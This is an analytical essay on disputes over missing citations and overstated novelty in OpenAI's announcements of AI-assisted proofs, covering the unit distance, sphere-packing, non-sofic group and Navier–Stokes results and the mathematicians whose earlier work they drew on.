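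Melanie Matchett Wood explained in the companion paper by Alon and colleagues why a model's omissions are harder to interpret than a person's. If a human author leaves out a related paper, colleagues assume the author didn't know it, since the profession requires people to cite whatever influenced them. Nobody can assume this about ChatGPT, which is in some sense "familiar" with all the earlier work. But it isn't safe to assume that ChatGPT used the paper either, because a model trained on a paper may still have worked out the same step another way.

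Missing sources also add to hype, even when nobody lies. Readers judge originality by how far a result goes beyond what people already knew, so it looks more original when they can't see the earlier work. If the write-up leaves out that three of a proof's four main steps were already in print, most readers will credit the model with all four.

A company can repair much of the damage by searching the literature after the model finishes. OpenAI had a good tool for this in GPT-5, which had found published solutions to the problems Kevin Weil falsely claimed it had solved.

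### The sources of the unit distance proof

OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem cites the theorems of Golod and Shafarevich. Wood nevertheless wrote that it did not appropriately reference a history of closely related ideas. She didn't list the omissions one by one, but the companion paper traces most of the argument to earlier work:

| Step in the proof | Earlier work | How the earlier use differed |
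|---|---|---|
| Sorting combinations of prime factors into classes and using the fullest class | Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh | They needed one number from the field, whereas this proof needs many |
| Making chosen primes split in every field of a tower | Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna | They obtained infinitely many such primes, whereas the model needed only finitely many |
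| Building high-dimensional grids from towers | Hendrik Lenstra for codes; Simon Litsyn and Michael Tsfasman for sphere packings | Their problems were high-dimensional from the start |

Sawin gives similar credits in his own paper and adds that Ellenberg and Venkatesh had followed a suggestion by Philippe Michel and Kannan Soundararajan. Mathematicians thus credit even a colleague's suggestion, which a model could hardly reconstruct from its training.

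According to Wood, OpenAI's paper was missing citations. This did little damage, because the companion paper supplied the history on the day of the announcement.

The evidence on plagiarism is thinner. Victor Wang thought the chain of thought probably showed that the model had used the work of Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Without accusing anyone, he asked whether the three had expected an AI to derive "headline results" from their papers, possibly with large financial consequences. He also asked whether mathematicians who post their work freely online want it to be free for AI as well. A citation would not answer these questions, which concern consent and money.

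### The sphere-packing proof

When OpenAI announced the ten Astra results in August, it had no companion paper to fill the gaps in its account of earlier work. It said that the problems "have seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Within days, specialists objected to how it had treated earlier work on two of the problems.

One was sphere packing, which asks how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Nobody knows the answer in spaces of very many dimensions, so mathematicians look for upper limits. Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies had shown how to get such a limit from any function that satisfies certain conditions, some on the function and some on its Fourier transform, which describes the function as a combination of waves. Satisfying both sets of conditions at once is hard. The Mellin transform, which describes how a function behaves under stretching, turns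 the relation between a function and its Fourier transform into a simple formula.

OpenAI's write-up presented the use of the Mellin transform on these functions as its first new idea. Stephen Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, pointed out in *Does the inability to perform simple literature/web searches really reflect "superhuman intelligence"?* (2026) that this use had already appeared in Section 5 of a 2016 paper he wrote with a collaborator, which OpenAI did not cite. He reported that a Google search for "Cohn Elkies Mellin Transform" had returned the 2016 paper first, until OpenAI's publication ranked above it an hour later.

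This shows that a citation is missing and that the novelty was overstated. To support the charge of plagiarism, Miller argued that OpenAI had surely trained its models on the paper, and asked what else could explain the similarity. Rediscovery could also explain it. The Mellin transform is a standard tool for functions that depend only on distance, so a strong analyst might try it here without having seen Miller's paper. OpenAI is in a much better position than Miller to find out which explanation is right.

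Miller told Howlett that OpenAI was ignoring other people's work "in a deliberate way", that the problem seemed "completely systematic" and that it pointed to research misconduct. In his own note, he more cautiously suggests that either OpenAI was careless or its model had absorbed the literature so thoroughly that the company could no longer find the right sources. He says he would like to believe the second explanation. He also says he stopped looking after the second page, so he has only one example, which is weak evidence of a "systematic" problem. The known facts fit carelessness better than intent, but Wood had warned in May about missing references, and one web search would have found the paper.

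Miller was "deeply impressed" by the theorem despite the omission. He compared OpenAI to an academic who announces a stunning result but plagiarizes some less critical details, and wrote that such a person gets both the recognition and the embarrassment.

### The non-sofic group

The other complaint was about the first group known not to be sofic, which means that it cannot be approximated by finite permutations. The result stunned Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, until he read the proof as he would have read one written by a human. He and some colleagues found that its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019.

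The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest identified these as a result by its researcher Gábor Kun and another by Kun and Andreas Thom of the Dresden University of Technology. HUN-REN, the Hungarian research network that includes the institute, said the new proof relied "crucially" on both. Kun's own theorem is about groups with Kazhdan's property (T), a strong form of rigidity. Finite graphs that approximate such a group must essentially break up into expanders, which are sparse but very well connected graphs. This severely limits what an approximation can look like, which helps in proving that a group has none.

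Fournier-Facio said OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to attribute these ideas in the paper. He blamed a "big PR machine" that "does not care about being 100 percent accurate". So his main complaint was that the announcement claimed too much novelty, although Howlett's article presents both cases as failures to cite properly. The article doesn't name Kun, who worked on both earlier papers, and Scientific American had to correct its description of Thom's part in them.

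Thom had as much reason as anyone to resent the announcement, but he called the proof "creative and at the same time elementary".

The claim about a decade without progress was arguably true only of "the main result", since nobody had shown that a non-sofic group existed. Most readers would have taken it to mean that mathematicians were stuck, but the 2019 paper had supplied part of the key step. Howlett reports that OpenAI later changed the wording to make it more accurate.

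OpenAI told Howlett that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". It planned small updates to the paper. The *Leiden Declaration*, which OpenAI had mentioned respectfully in its announcement, sets a higher standard by making human authors responsible for "the completeness and accuracy of citations" as well as for correctness. Miller had received no reply by 16 August.

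Poor writing makes missing sources harder to spot, because an expert who might recognize a step from earlier work has to find that step first. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Henry Yuen complained that the write-up of another August result explained routine material at length and then introduced its crucial step deep in the paper "without any fuss or fanfare". He asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar.

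According to 信報財經新聞's *陶哲軒等25名菲爾茲獎得主發聲明 批AI公司正摧毁數學*, the 25 Fields Medallists said in their September declaration that teams often released AI results too quickly to cite earlier work properly, which led to disputes over attribution and even plagiarism. Such haste may explain why OpenAI missed obscure sources, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI missed the top result of a simple search.

### Navier–Stokes

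The September dispute also involved work that was not yet published. Shortly before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had used AI to help solve several problems about fluids. In particular, they had shown that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can develop a singularity when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later.

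Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that both AI teams relied heavily on the work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain. Their method combines an infinite sequence of well-behaved flows into one that develops a singularity. By 2023 they had made it work for a version of the Euler equations, but the Millennium problem requires a smooth force and theirs was not smooth. The AI teams found ways to make it smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

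OpenAI's announcement did not mention Córdoba or Martínez-Zoroa. An announcement doesn't have to credit all earlier work, but this one mentioned Jean Leray's 1934 work and congratulated Buckmaster and Alpöge. The omission is more serious than the one Miller found, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had supplied the strategy rather than a single step.

#### Did OpenAI use the pair's work?

Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had learned which approach he and Alpöge were taking and then raced ahead with it, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). OpenAI says it started on 1 September after hearing a rumour that two Millennium problems had been solved, and only later realized that the rumour was related to the pair. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.

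According to Scientific American, Sébastien Bubeck told reporters that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to the Spanish mathematicians', but he denied any influence. The similarity is weak evidence of a leak, because OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet and may have found the method in the mathematicians' published papers. OpenAI also says it assigned separate groups of agents to each official version of the problem, including the ones that allow an outside force. However, the rumour did encourage OpenAI to try the problem.

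An influence through training is harder to rule out. Buckmaster says he and Alpöge put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex throughout the project. OpenAI could not "rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. TNW's *OpenAI’s Bubeck denies trying to cut Anthropic mathematician from credit* lists facts that would help settle the matter, such as which products and plans the pair used, whether OpenAI could train on that data, and what the agents' logs contain.

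Thom raised a similar suspicion about the August result. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that he accused OpenAI of misleading him about whether his private ChatGPT sessions were in the training data behind the non-sofic proof. OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts. No public evidence so far shows that private material contributed to either proof. If it did, a literature search could not reveal the contribution, because the material was unpublished.

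#### The offers of credit

Buckmaster also alleged that Bubeck had wanted Alpöge removed as an author because he worked for Anthropic. Bubeck replied that he had never asked to take Alpöge's name off Alpöge's own work. He said they had been discussing a rewrite of OpenAI's proof, with Buckmaster as lead author, and he had remarked that things would be simpler if Alpöge did not work for Anthropic. The two men may be describing the same conversation. Bubeck apologized for asking why Buckmaster would risk his career, a question Buckmaster had taken as a threat. TNW notes that no independent process has tested either account.

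The proposed rewrite fits awkwardly with OpenAI's August statement that claiming human authorship for an entirely AI-generated proof would misrepresent how it came about. Buckmaster had not found the proof, though he could have earned credit for explaining it, as Gowers had suggested in general. Bubeck had gone further in his first message to Alpöge, offering the pair "all the academic accolades", but at that point he believed they had solved the Navier–Stokes problem themselves.

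Bubeck also said his team had no research-level expertise in fluid dynamics and so could not have contributed meaningfully to the mathematics. This supports his claim that people did not supply the ideas, but it also means the team was ill-equipped to recognize whose ideas the agents had used.

### What proper credit would have changed

Full citations would not have made any of these theorems less true or easier to prove. The people who knew the sources best mostly still admired the results. Alon and colleagues praised the unit distance proof in the same paper that described the earlier work it drew on. According to the references in MathWorld, Kun and Thom had written a paper on further non-sofic groups by 20 August and Fournier-Facio had written another, so they evidently thought the August result was worth building on.

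Citations would have changed how much of each achievement people credited to AI. Fournier-Facio considered the soficity result less novel after he traced where its key step came from. Whether combining known ideas counts as insight is a separate question, but people need to know which ideas in a proof were already known before they can ask it.

Credit matters most in the Navier–Stokes case. OpenAI's agents completed a strategy that two people had spent years developing, but a reader of the company's announcement could conclude that the agents had devised all of it in 88 hours. The last step was still a major achievement, and the strategy's originators had not managed it. "It would have been nice to do this ourselves," Martínez-Zoroa told Quanta Magazine.

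The strategy also shaped what the agents proved. Scientific American reports that many experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem as having no outside force, and that nobody knows whether the method can work without one. Some may therefore see the solution as a loophole, even though it answers the official question.

Leaving out a name does OpenAI little harm, but mathematicians depend on credit for jobs, grants and prizes. Buckmaster thinks Martínez-Zoroa, who finished his doctorate only in 2021, deserves a Fields Medal for this work.
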